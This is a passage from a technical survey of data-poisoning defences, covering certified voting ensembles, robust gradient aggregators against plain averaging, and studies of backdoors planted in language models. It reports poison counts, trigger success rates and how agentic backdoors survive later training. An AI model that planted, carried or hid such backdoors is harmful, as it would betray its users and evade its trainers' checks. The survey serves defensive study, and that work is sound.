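Like the median, a vote suppresses rare information. If only ten training examples contain a fact, at most ten of 250 submodels are trained on it. Voting is still close to optimal if the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues holds.

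Most of the accuracy lost by splitting the training data can be recovered if the adversary can change labels but not images. Each submodel can then learn visual features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this raised the accuracy of the vote on photographs from 44.5% to 89.0%, and for half of the test images, flipping 392 labels could not change the prediction.

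### Larger certificates from the same votes

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) give each example to several submodels. They might split the data into 4,000 small parts and train 4,000 submodels on 16 parts each, so that each submodel still trains on 1/250 of the data. A poisoned example then reaches 16 submodels, and in the worst case all of them switch to "dog". How much this reduces cat's lead over dog depends on how the 16 currently vote. If ten vote for cat, four for dog and two for something else, the lead shrinks by 10 · 2 + 2 = 22 votes, compared with 32 if all 16 voted for cat.

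*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for losing classes. The two classes with the most votes go to a second round, in which every submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. In the earlier example, suppose eight of the ten submodels that voted for other animals prefer cat to dog. The second round then ends 158 to 92, and the certificate covers 32 poisons instead of 29. The certificate must also hold against attacks that eliminate cat in the first round or bring a third class into the second, but either would take at least 40 poisons here.

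The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a certified correct label when each submodel trains on a fiftieth of the data. In the last row, 16 networks train on each part with different random seeds, and their average scores determine that part's vote.

| Method | Networks trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
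| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.6% | 48.9% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 37.1% | 22.1% |
| 16 networks per part with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

With 32 networks per part, the share for 20 changes (only 0.04% of the training set) rose to 47.6%. This result may be an outlier, because doubling the number of networks made almost no difference for traffic signs or for CIFAR-10 with 250 parts.

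A run-off requires no extra training. With 250 parts, training the submodels for simple partitioning took about three hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with each example in 16 submodels. When there were many poisons, simple partitioning with a run-off often gave larger certified shares than Finite Aggregation.

Submodels can also train on random samples of the data, as in the previous section's bagging method. Wang and colleagues report that such methods certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisons and less than 25% against 20. Simple partitioning certified more than 46% and about 34%, respectively, with a different number of parts for each figure. Each certificate from random samples also has a small chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of predictions.

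### Limiting training or counting votes

In Abstract Gradient Training, a poisoned example can affect every step that uses it, and each change it makes to the parameters alters the later gradients of all the other examples. The intervals have to cover all these effects. With voting, a poisoned example affects only one submodel, so the certificate doesn't depend on the number of steps, the number of parameters or the size of any gradient.

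Sosnin and colleagues compared a vote of 3,000 submodels with Abstract Gradient Training on handwritten digits with flipped labels. The vote had a higher guaranteed accuracy in every case they tested, but it took about 20 hours of training and multiplied the memory requirement by 3,000, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. The submodels were also larger than the linear classifier they were compared with, so the difference in accuracy doesn't come from the certification method alone.

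Abstract Gradient Training can give guarantees against some attacks for which voting gives none. If an adversary slightly changes every training example, every part contains poisoned examples, and the vote count guarantees nothing. The parameter intervals may still be narrow enough to be useful, as they were for the electricity records. They also bound numerical predictions and average error, whereas the vote certificates described here apply only to a choice between classes.

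Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. A vote certificate counts a submodel as lost if its part contains even one poison, whether or not that poison changes its vote. If the intervals showed that each submodel withstands two poisons, forcing the tie between cat and dog would take at least 90 poisons instead of 30. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) applies a related idea to changed labels, using information from inside the submodels to calculate how much the whole ensemble withstands.

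### What certificates leave open

A prediction without a certificate may still be safe. The slope in the earlier example stayed above 1.6 after its certificate had disappeared, and 30 poisoned examples change the cat image's label only if every one of them changes its submodel's vote. The share of inputs with certificates is therefore a lower bound on the share that are safe, and the true share may be much higher.

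Each certificate also applies to only one input. With Deep Partition Aggregation and 50 parts, about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images are certified to keep their correct label under 20 changes to the training set. An adversary might be able to change the predicted label of any other test image, including the most important one.

The certified share can be lower than the accuracy guaranteed under any single attack, because the calculation lets the adversary choose new poisons for each image. If an adversary can change either of two correct predictions but not both, the certified share is 0%, although at least half of the predictions remain correct under any one attack. For one change to the CIFAR-10 training set, again with 50 parts, Wang and colleagues calculated a certified share of 67.9% and a guaranteed accuracy of 68.8%. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language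 Generation* (2026) gives the second kind of guarantee, a collective certificate, in which the adversary must use one set of poisons for all the inputs.

Finally, a certificate shows only that poisoning has not changed the answer, which may be wrong for other reasons. The vote on an image with a backdoor trigger has a certificate like any other, so a few poisons can't make the trigger work. But *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection assumes the trigger fails without poisons. If a sticker on a stop sign already misleads submodels trained on clean data, the certificate will apply to a wrong answer.

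## Experiments on small models: attacks, robust aggregators and plain averaging

A certificate gives a number of poisoned examples that a model will withstand, while a successful attack gives a number that it won't. Most such attacks target image classifiers and regressions small enough to train many times. The images usually come from MNIST or CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time.

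### Attacks within the honest spread

Early robust rules such as Krum screen for gradients that lie far from the others. In 2019, Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg published A Little Is Enough, an attack that avoids such outliers by keeping every hostile gradient a moderate distance from the honest mean in every coordinate. The attack works because honest gradients often differ from one another by far more than the length of their mean, so a hostile gradient can oppose the mean without being an outlier.

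Suppose a batch has 90 honest gradients with many coordinates, and the honest values in each coordinate have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten hostile gradients have the value −0.95 in every coordinate, which is one standard deviation below the honest mean. Almost a third of honest values are farther from the mean than that. The mean of all 100 gradients is −0.05 in every coordinate, so the next step moves the model in the opposite direction to the one the honest gradients would give.

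Two robust rules, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, do worse than plain averaging in this example because they discard honest gradients and keep hostile ones. A trimmed mean that drops ten values at each end drops mostly honest ones and outputs roughly −0.07. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages many low-scoring vectors instead of choosing one, keeps 88 of the 100 gradients, including all ten hostile ones, and outputs about −0.06. The hostile gradients get the lowest scores because they are identical and are no farther from the honest ones than the honest ones are from each other.

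Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta exploited a related weakness with an attack called Inner Product Manipulation. Theorems about robust aggregators bound the distance between an aggregator's output and the honest mean. If that bound exceeds the length of the honest mean, the output can point the opposite way, and training then raises the loss. The danger grows as training converges, because the honest mean shrinks while the differences between examples remain.

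Later defences tried to reduce the spread of the gradients before aggregating them. If every honest worker in the example sends an average of 100 independent gradients, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. Hostile gradients one standard deviation below the mean then lower the overall mean only from 0.05 to 0.04. Using momentum on each worker also reduces the spread, but it can't remove systematic differences between workers. Other researchers therefore added either nearest neighbour mixing or bucketing, which averages small random groups of gradients before the robust rule combines them.

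### From hostile gradients to real images

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether training images could do the same damage to a neural network as these attacks, which send gradients directly. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data. At each step, the attacker knew the model's current parameters and the aggregator, but not the honest examples in the batch, so it estimated their gradients from similar images. It computed a hostile gradient, then adjusted the pixels of its poisoned images so that their gradients matched the hostile one as closely as possible.

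The experiments used three kinds of hostile gradient. Gradient ascent is meant to reverse the batch's average gradient. The orthogonal attack is meant to turn that average perpendicular to the honest one, so that training stalls. The third is a version of A Little Is Enough in which the distance from the honest mean is chosen to shift the aggregator's output as far as possible.

With plain averaging, all three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10% when the attacker sent gradients directly and these made up 1% of each batch. The table shows the results for Multi-Krum set to withstand poisons making up 10% of each batch. The last two columns give the share of poisons that Multi-Krum kept when the attacker had to submit images instead of gradients.

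| Attack | Accuracy with 5% hostile gradients | Accuracy with 10% hostile gradients | Poisoned images kept at 5% | Poisoned images kept at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 63.2% | 33.7% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Orthogonal | 65.3% | 65.9% | 0.03% | 18% |
| A Little Is Enough | 15.0% | 10.4% | 91% | 97% |

Poisoned images were less effective than direct gradients. With plain averaging and 1% poisons, images based on gradient ascent or the orthogonal attack at most slowed training slightly. Images based on A Little Is Enough made training diverge in three of four runs, even though all their pixel values were valid. Against plain averaging, this attack doesn't need to stay within the spread of the honest gradients, because moving farther away always shifts the mean more. Against Multi-Krum, 5% poisons of this kind reduced accuracy drastically.

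Multi-Krum kept 92% of the images made with the A Little Is Enough attack, even when they made up only 1% of the batch. But Bouaziz and colleagues found that keeping a high share of the poisoned images didn't always go with a large loss of accuracy. Overall, Multi-Krum made the model more robust but slightly less accurate.

The update rule also mattered. Adam, a widely used training method, rescales each coordinate of the update according to the recent size of its gradients. Under Adam with plain averaging, hostile gradients still reduced accuracy to 10%, but poisoned images mainly delayed training. When 20% of the images were poisoned ones based on gradient ascent, the model took 34 passes instead of four to reach its best accuracy, which was 61.2% instead of 67.1%.

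The attack also weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues restricted the poisoned images. It did the most damage when pixel values were unlimited, less when they had to be valid, and the least when each poisoned image had to be very close to a real one. Stopping training early limited the damage. Attacks also worked on a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, but they succeeded less often and required more poisoned images.

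These experiments show that the limits on the gradients an image can produce don't always protect a neural network. But the attacker made new images at every step for the model's current parameters, which an ordinary poisoner can't do, so the experiments don't show that someone who posts images on the web could carry out this attack. Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now.

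### RandEigen against ten attacks

The hostile gradients in the first example look ordinary when each coordinate is checked separately, but they all lie in the same direction from the honest mean. Spectral filters search for this pattern. Lee and colleagues tested their fast filter, RandEigen, against ten attacks, mostly in federated learning with an attacker who controlled gradients directly. Some attacks were meant to lower overall accuracy, and others to cause particular errors or plant backdoors. Most of the models were image classifiers, and some were language models.

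RandEigen countered all ten attacks. It still worked when 20% of the gradients were hostile, although its theorem covers only fractions up to 1/12 (about 8%). Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Lee and colleagues also report good results in ordinary training on a single computer, where the adversary poisons data instead of sending hostile gradients.

The practical results are far better than the theorem's bound, which allows errors of more than 100 standard deviations. But the attacks may have been relatively easy to filter. Lee and colleagues plotted gradients from several of them, and the poisoned gradients were much longer than the honest ones. One of the attacks, HiDRA, adapts to its target, but it exploits aggregators that always give the same output for the same input. RandEigen removes gradients at random, so its success against HiDRA does not show how it would perform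 against an attack designed for that random removal.

### Stealthy poisons in regression

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) considered an attacker who wants to avoid detection. Earlier attacks on regression mostly tried to maximize the damage from each poisoned example, which pushed features and labels to the ends of their permitted ranges. A filter that rejects extreme values can catch such examples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead gave the attacker two goals, a large error in the model and a low risk of detection, and varied the balance between them.

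Stealthy poisoned examples each do less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider such an attack realistic for data from industrial sensors. Many sensors come from the same few suppliers and have the same flaws, so compromising more of them may take little extra effort.

The attacker in the tests knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Even so, the poisoned examples got past existing defences for linear regression and neural networks, and some defended models did worse than models with no defence.

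A defence can increase the damage from poisoning. TRIM, for example, repeatedly fits a model to the part of the data with the smallest errors. Suppose five honest examples have the same input and the labels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the best prediction is 2. An adversary adds two examples with the label 3.5, which is within the honest range. The plain mean is then 2.43. Given the correct number of poisoned examples, TRIM keeps the five examples that fit best. It starts from the plain mean, soon discards the honest 0 and 1, and settles on a prediction of 3.2. Its error is 1.2, almost three times that of the plain mean.

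This can happen only because the honest labels vary. If they were all 2, TRIM would discard both poisoned examples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that noise and uncertainty in the model's predictions were central to the success of stealthy attacks.

Their own defence, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and uses this to decide which examples to reject. Unlike most earlier defences, it doesn't require the user to know what fraction of the examples are poisoned. It did better than those defences when the attack was stealthy and there were many poisoned examples.

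### Why plain averaging can have the better guarantee

The standard argument against the mean assumes that one input can be arbitrarily large. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, which Jie Peng, Weiyu Li and Qing Ling published in 2024 and extended with Stefan Vlaski in 2025, drops this assumption. In its analysis, poisoned workers can change only the labels of their examples, and they compute their gradients correctly.

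For many classifiers, changing labels can't make a gradient arbitrarily long. Softmax regression gives each class a probability, and its gradient for a class is the input vector times a number between −1 and 1. The example's full gradient is therefore at most twice as long as its input vector, whatever label the adversary chooses. But in linear regression, a label of a million can produce a gradient with a length of about a million, so bounding the gradient would also require a limit on the labels.

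The theory uses three quantities:

- δ is the fraction of workers that are poisoned.
- A is the greatest possible distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the mean of the honest workers' gradients.
- ξ is the greatest possible distance between an honest worker's gradient and that same mean, so it measures heterogeneity.

Poisoned workers have a share δ of the total weight, so they can move the plain mean by at most δA. After long training, the remaining error, measured as the average squared length of the honest gradient, is of order δ²A². For robust aggregators, the error depends on ξ, because these rules may treat unusual honest gradients as hostile.

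If the workers' data differ strongly, as in softmax regression when each class belongs to a single worker, A and ξ are of similar size. The guarantees can then be compared directly, though the table leaves out constant factors.

| Aggregator | Order of the error | Multiple of the mean's error at δ = 10% | Multiple at δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 1.6 | 6.3 |
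| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 10 | 3.3 |

FABA repeatedly removes the gradient farthest from the mean of those that remain. Centred clipping limits each gradient's distance from a reference point rather than the gradient's length. No method that treats all workers alike can guarantee an error below δ²/8 times the smaller of A² and ξ², so the mean is optimal here up to a constant factor.

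The constant factors make the gap between the guarantees much wider. The bound proved for the trimmed mean includes a factor of 9, and another factor equal to the number of honest workers if the model has at least that many parameters. With one poisoned worker in ten, and A equal to ξ, this bound is about 127 times as large as the plain mean's. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so the trimmed mean need not do worse in practice.

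The result is harder to interpret if every worker holds a single training example. In softmax regression, A and ξ are then always of similar size, because an honest example that the model gets badly wrong has about as long a gradient as a mislabelled one. But A and ξ cover every possible setting of the parameters. Once a model has learned the honest examples well, its gradients are short on most of them and long on the mislabelled ones, so a robust rule may be able to tell the two groups apart.

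### Ten workers with similar or different data

The experiments in the *Mean Aggregator* paper used ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker changed every label b to 9 − b, so that a 2 became a 7. In another, it gave each example the label that was least likely under the current model. The experiments trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

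When all workers had similar data, almost every aggregator came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. The plain mean was visibly worse than the others in softmax regression. When each worker held only one class, the plain mean had the highest accuracy for every model, though it also fell short of training without an attack. The trimmed mean failed for both neural networks. With two or three poisoned workers, the plain mean generally still had the highest accuracy on such data.

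Giving each worker only one class is an extreme case. Every training image of the poisoned worker's digit has a wrong label, so the model can't learn that digit correctly under any aggregator. At best, an aggregator can protect accuracy on the other nine. A rule that discards an unusual honest worker may also prevent the model from learning that worker's digit. The plain mean avoids this problem because it includes every worker.

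A further test on MNIST used a parameter β to vary how unevenly the classes were spread, with lower values meaning more uneven data. The table gives the small neural network's accuracy with one poisoned worker. LFighter defends against label flipping by grouping similar gradients and discarding the groups that look poisoned.

| β | Labels the poisoned worker flipped | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
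|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

When the poisoned worker flipped all its labels, the mean had the highest accuracy only at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, its accuracy was 11 percentage points lower than that of FABA and LFighter. The mean did better under weaker attacks. At β = 0.03, for example, it had the highest accuracy when the worker flipped at most 80% of its labels.

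The last two rows also show why the mean came out ahead. At β = 0.01, the mean lost 9.5 percentage points under attack and the trimmed mean lost only 7.5. The trimmed mean still ended up far lower because it was already 14.5 points below the mean before any attack. Plain averaging did better in this case because it keeps unusual honest data.

### Networks without a central server

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended the argument to networks without a central server. Each computer, called an agent, trains its own model and repeatedly combines it with its neighbours' models, using either a robust aggregator or a weighted mean.

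Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on MNIST with ten agents that each held images of one digit. One agent changed its labels from b to 9 − b. The weighted mean remained accurate in both network layouts they compared, but in the fan-shaped one, all five robust aggregators were less accurate than the weighted mean.

Poisoned agents can be a small share of the network but a large share of the inputs to one honest agent. If an honest agent has two neighbours and one is poisoned, it combines three models, including its own, so a third of its inputs are poisoned even if only a tenth of all agents are. FABA has no guarantee when that share reaches a third. The weighted mean avoids this problem because its weights preserve the average over the whole network. Repeated mixing therefore gives every agent equal influence, and the poisoned agents together have a tenth of the total.

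The weighted mean can also do better than a robust aggregator when groups of honest agents are connected only through a poisoned one. A robust aggregator that ignores the poisoned agent cuts these groups off from each other. The weighted mean keeps them connected under label poisoning, because the poisoned agent still passes on what it has learned from its neighbours. An agent that could send any model would not have to do this, and the guarantee for the weighted mean would no longer hold. Even under label poisoning, Peng and colleagues claim an advantage for the weighted mean only when the agents' data differ strongly.

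### Label flips chosen at every step

An attacker who controls only labels can do more harm by choosing which ones to change. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied an attacker who sees the model's parameters and gradients at every step. The attacker controls part of each batch and may change a limited share of the labels in that part, but can't alter or add images.

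For softmax regression with plain averaging, they derived a rule for choosing the label changes that oppose the honest gradient most strongly. The rule is provably optimal for a single step. It is easy to compute because each label change shifts the gradient independently of the others, so the attacker can rank all possible changes by their effect.

The same property limits the damage per step. If every input vector has length 1, changing one label changes that example's gradient by a vector of length √2. Changing 5% of the labels therefore moves the mean gradient by at most 0.07. This shift may be small compared with the honest mean gradient at the start of training, but that gradient shrinks as the model improves, and the shift can eventually exceed it.

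El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar data for all workers. Changing 5% of the labels was enough to lower accuracy or make training unstable, and changes chosen by the attacker generally did more harm than the same number of random ones. For a given number of changes, the attacker did more damage with access to more examples, because it could pick the most harmful labels to change from a larger pool.

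The attack also worked against the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean in a small neural network, although its rule was derived for plain averaging. It did nearly as much damage there as the A Little Is Enough attack with the same fraction of hostile workers. Clipping would probably not have helped much, since the average length of the attacker's gradients was within 3% of the honest average.

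The trimmed mean in these tests dropped 10% of the values at each end, while the attacker changed between 5% and 45% of the labels. Most of these attacks therefore exceeded what the trimmed mean can withstand even in theory. The median doesn't have this problem, because it can tolerate bad inputs up to one half. The version of the A Little Is Enough attack used for comparison stayed a fixed three standard deviations from the honest mean, and an attacker who tuned this distance might have done more damage.

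### Why the label-flipping results differ

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that label changes harm robust aggregators even when all workers have similar data. In the *Mean Aggregator* experiments, robust aggregators did well when workers had similar data and had trouble only when the data differed. The two studies used different conditions in several respects.

| Condition | *Mean Aggregator* | El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi |
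|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the labels | A fixed rule, or the current model's least likely label | An attacker who picks the most harmful changes at each step |
| Honest data | From similar to one class per worker | Similar for all workers |
| Amount of poison | One worker in ten, in some tests two or three | 5% to 45% of the labels in tests of robust rules |
| Trimming level | Equal to the number of poisoned workers | Always 10% at each end |

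The choice of labels probably explains much of the difference. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tried random label changes against the median and the trimmed mean, and the random changes consistently did less harm than chosen ones. The amount of poison and the trimming level matter too, especially for the trimmed mean.

The studies do not contradict each other on whether plain averaging is better. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi show that robust rules can fail against chosen labels, but not that the mean would have done better in the same test. The mean's guarantee covers their attack, because A limits the effect of any choice of labels, but a guarantee of order δ²A² can still allow a large loss of accuracy. In the *Mean Aggregator* experiments, the attack that used the least likely label also adapted to the model at every step, and the mean did best against it when each worker held one class. But neither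 study tested the attack of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi on workers with very different data, where the mean's theoretical advantage is greatest.

Before choosing plain averaging, a trainer would need to know that the adversary can change only labels and that honest sources differ strongly. If the adversary can also send gradients or choose images, the results of Bouaziz and colleagues apply, and 1% poisoned data may be enough to ruin a model trained by plain averaging.

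### Attacks that nobody has tried

Bouaziz and colleagues tested Multi-Krum with 5% hostile gradients. Accuracy was at least 63% under gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack, but only 15% under A Little Is Enough. Tests with only the first two attacks would have made the defence look sound. A defence's accuracy under known attacks is therefore only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst attack.

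Testing more attacks lowers the risk of missing a serious one, but no one can calculate by how much. Published attacks aren't a random sample of all possible attacks, and many exploit the same weakness. An aggregator can withstand ten attacks that produce unusually long gradients and still fail against one that doesn't.

An attack may also fail because it was poorly chosen. Bouaziz and colleagues couldn't stop training under Adam with poisoned images, perhaps because no suitable images exist or perhaps because their search didn't find them. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's label changes are the most harmful ones for a single step under plain averaging. A sequence of changes planned for the whole training run, or a rule for changing labels designed against the median, might do more harm.

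Most of these experiments measure average accuracy, which can stay high while a backdoor works perfectly. Of the studies described here, only the one by Lee and colleagues also measured how often targeted attacks and backdoors succeeded.

Trying every possible attack would reveal the most damaging one, but this is feasible only for tiny problems, such as the ten-parameter classifier of Sosnin and colleagues. An adversary who may change ten labels among 60,000 digits has about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose which labels to change and what to change them to.

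## Evidence from language models and systems in use

In most of the attacks on small models, poisoned examples made up at least 1% of the data. For a language model trained on a large part of the web, 1% would be billions of words, which is more than most attackers could plant but also far more than a backdoor needs.

### How many poisons a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish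 after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

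*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B that tested a backdoor affecting how the model calls software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore depends on the behaviour and the setting, but much less on the amount of clean data.

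In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the further training that turns a language model into an agent. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task. The table gives the success rates at the end of training.

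| Model size | Trigger occurs naturally in the user's request | Attacker has to insert the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure overstates how often the command appears in any one attempt. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success, about 93% of tasks would have at least one success in 32 attempts. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so testing their abilities would not reveal the backdoor.

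At a rate of 0.1%, there were roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tested lower rates, training the largest model once at each rate with an inserted trigger. Success fell from 20% at the 0.1% rate to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text. Because the dataset size never changed, these runs can't show whether the number of poisons or their share matters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that a commercial model receives.

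### When the number matters and when the share does

A model based on the first section's clipping example shows why clean data may not dilute a backdoor. One parameter responds only to the trigger, so its gradient on clean examples is always zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 examples and each example's gradient clipped at 1, each poisoned example moves the parameter by at most 0.001. In one pass through the data, 250 poisoned examples can move it by up to 0.25, whether the dataset has 25,000 examples or 25 million. Extra clean examples add training steps, but those steps don't move the parameter back.

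In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a regression in which each example carries information about only one parameter, and measured the loss of accuracy on clean data. The training program limits each example's contribution to τ. A fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, and each poisoned example contributes as much as this limit allows.

If there are only a few clean examples per parameter, a single poisoned example can dominate the parameter it affects and cause an error of order τ. Only a fraction of the parameters, of order ε, is affected, so the average squared error is of order ετ². With many examples per parameter, every parameter is affected by some poisoned examples, but clean examples dilute them. Each parameter is then off by about ετ, and the average squared error is of order ε²τ². For ε = 0.01 and τ = 10, the average squared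 error is about 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, ignoring constants.

A lower τ reduces the damage from poisoned examples but also cuts off large honest contributions. Halder and colleagues calculated the best compromise for data in which the chance of a value above t is t^(−q). The lowest possible damage is of order ε^(q/(q + 2)) when data are scarce and ε^(2 − 2/q) when they are ample. At q = 2, these are √ε and ε, so removing 99% of the poisoned examples would reduce the damage by a factor of 10 with scarce data and 100 with ample data.

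The theory doesn't model backdoors, but the same reasoning applies to them. When many clean documents cover a subject, a larger dataset adds more clean evidence, so the share of poisoned examples matters, but for a rare trigger their number matters, because no amount of additional data provides clean evidence against it. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the strength of any defence likewise depends on the evidence available about a particular input.

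The share of training data that is poisoned does seem to affect general language ability. Halder and colleagues pretrained models with up to 774 million parameters and found that their perplexity on clean text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies did. The exponent changed with model size and training time, and their explanation of this relationship in language models still rests on unproven assumptions.

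### Would a limit on each example have stopped them?

No one appears to have published an experiment that pretrains a language model on poisoned text using per-example clipping, a median or any other robust aggregator. It is therefore unknown whether such an aggregator would have stopped the attacks of Souly and colleagues or Hu and colleagues, although the theorems show what it could guarantee.

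If the 13-billion-parameter model trains on its 260 billion tokens in batches of 1,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens each, the run has 130,000 steps. If each poisoned document falls within one sequence, at most 250 batches contain a poisoned document, and the chance that any batch contains more than two is about one in 6,500. An aggregator that withstands two poisoned documents per batch would almost certainly meet its theorem's conditions. With so few poisoned documents, random batches don't cause the difficulty they do when 1% of the data is poisoned.

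The theorem's guarantee is too weak to rule out the backdoor. A poisoned example whose gradient lies as far from the honest mean as a typical honest gradient shifts the plain mean of 1,000 gradients by 0.001 total standard deviations. The trimmed mean's guarantee allows a shift of 0.078, and no rule can guarantee a shift below 0.032. The plain mean therefore already stays well within the best possible guarantee while the model learns the backdoor.

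The attacks also don't seem to depend on a few very large updates. Souly and colleagues found that when they put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the model had to train on more of them before the backdoor worked. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A rule that blocks only large updates would do little against a backdoor that the model learns through many small ones.

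A median could still block the backdoor in the simple model above. In a batch with one poisoned example and 99 clean ones, the clean gradients for the trigger's parameter are all zero, so the median is zero and the parameter doesn't change. But the model would also fail to learn a harmless word that occurs once in a batch. In a real language model, however, a trigger mostly acts through parameters that ordinary text also uses. Clean gradients for these parameters vary, and a poisoned example's gradient can lie within their range.

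### Can gradients reveal the poisons?

Whether the gradients of poisoned text stand out depends on the method used to examine them. Lee and colleagues plotted unusually long poisoned gradients, including some from a language model. Their filter, RandEigen, also protected BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, during fine-tuning. In that test, 20 clients, one to four of them hostile, sent gradients over 20 steps. The attackers could send any gradient, so the result doesn't show how the filter would handle a few poisoned documents among billions.

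*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several methods for finding the training examples responsible for a backdoor, given a prompt that triggered it. The fine-tuning data contained 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Methods that compared gradients did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were very similar. A method that also used the model's internal representations of the text found the poisoned examples with nearly perfect precision.

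*GradSentry* (2026) reports that a filter found every poisoned example in fine-tuning data, whether poisoned examples made up 1% of the data or as much as 90%. The filter treats each example's gradient as a matrix and measures how evenly the gradient is spread over different directions. When 5% or less of the data was poisoned, the filter's F1 score averaged 82%. This score combines the share of poisoned examples that are flagged with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Since the filter missed none, roughly three in ten flagged examples must have been clean.

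The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. The failed methods searched for training examples whose gradients matched that of a particular prompt, while GradSentry examines the shape of one gradient at a time. Clipping and most robust aggregators rely on poisoned gradients being unusually long or far from the mean, and neither result shows that they are. A filter based on shape could remove poisoned examples before training even if an aggregator would have kept them.

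### Clipping and noise in a three-billion-parameter model

In DP-SGD, a smaller ε means more noise and a stronger privacy guarantee. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, tested DP-SGD against a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned the model to classify 67,349 short texts by sentiment. Without poisons or a defence, its accuracy was 95.8%.

| Poisons | Attack success without defence | Attack success at ε = 8 | Attack success at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
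|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

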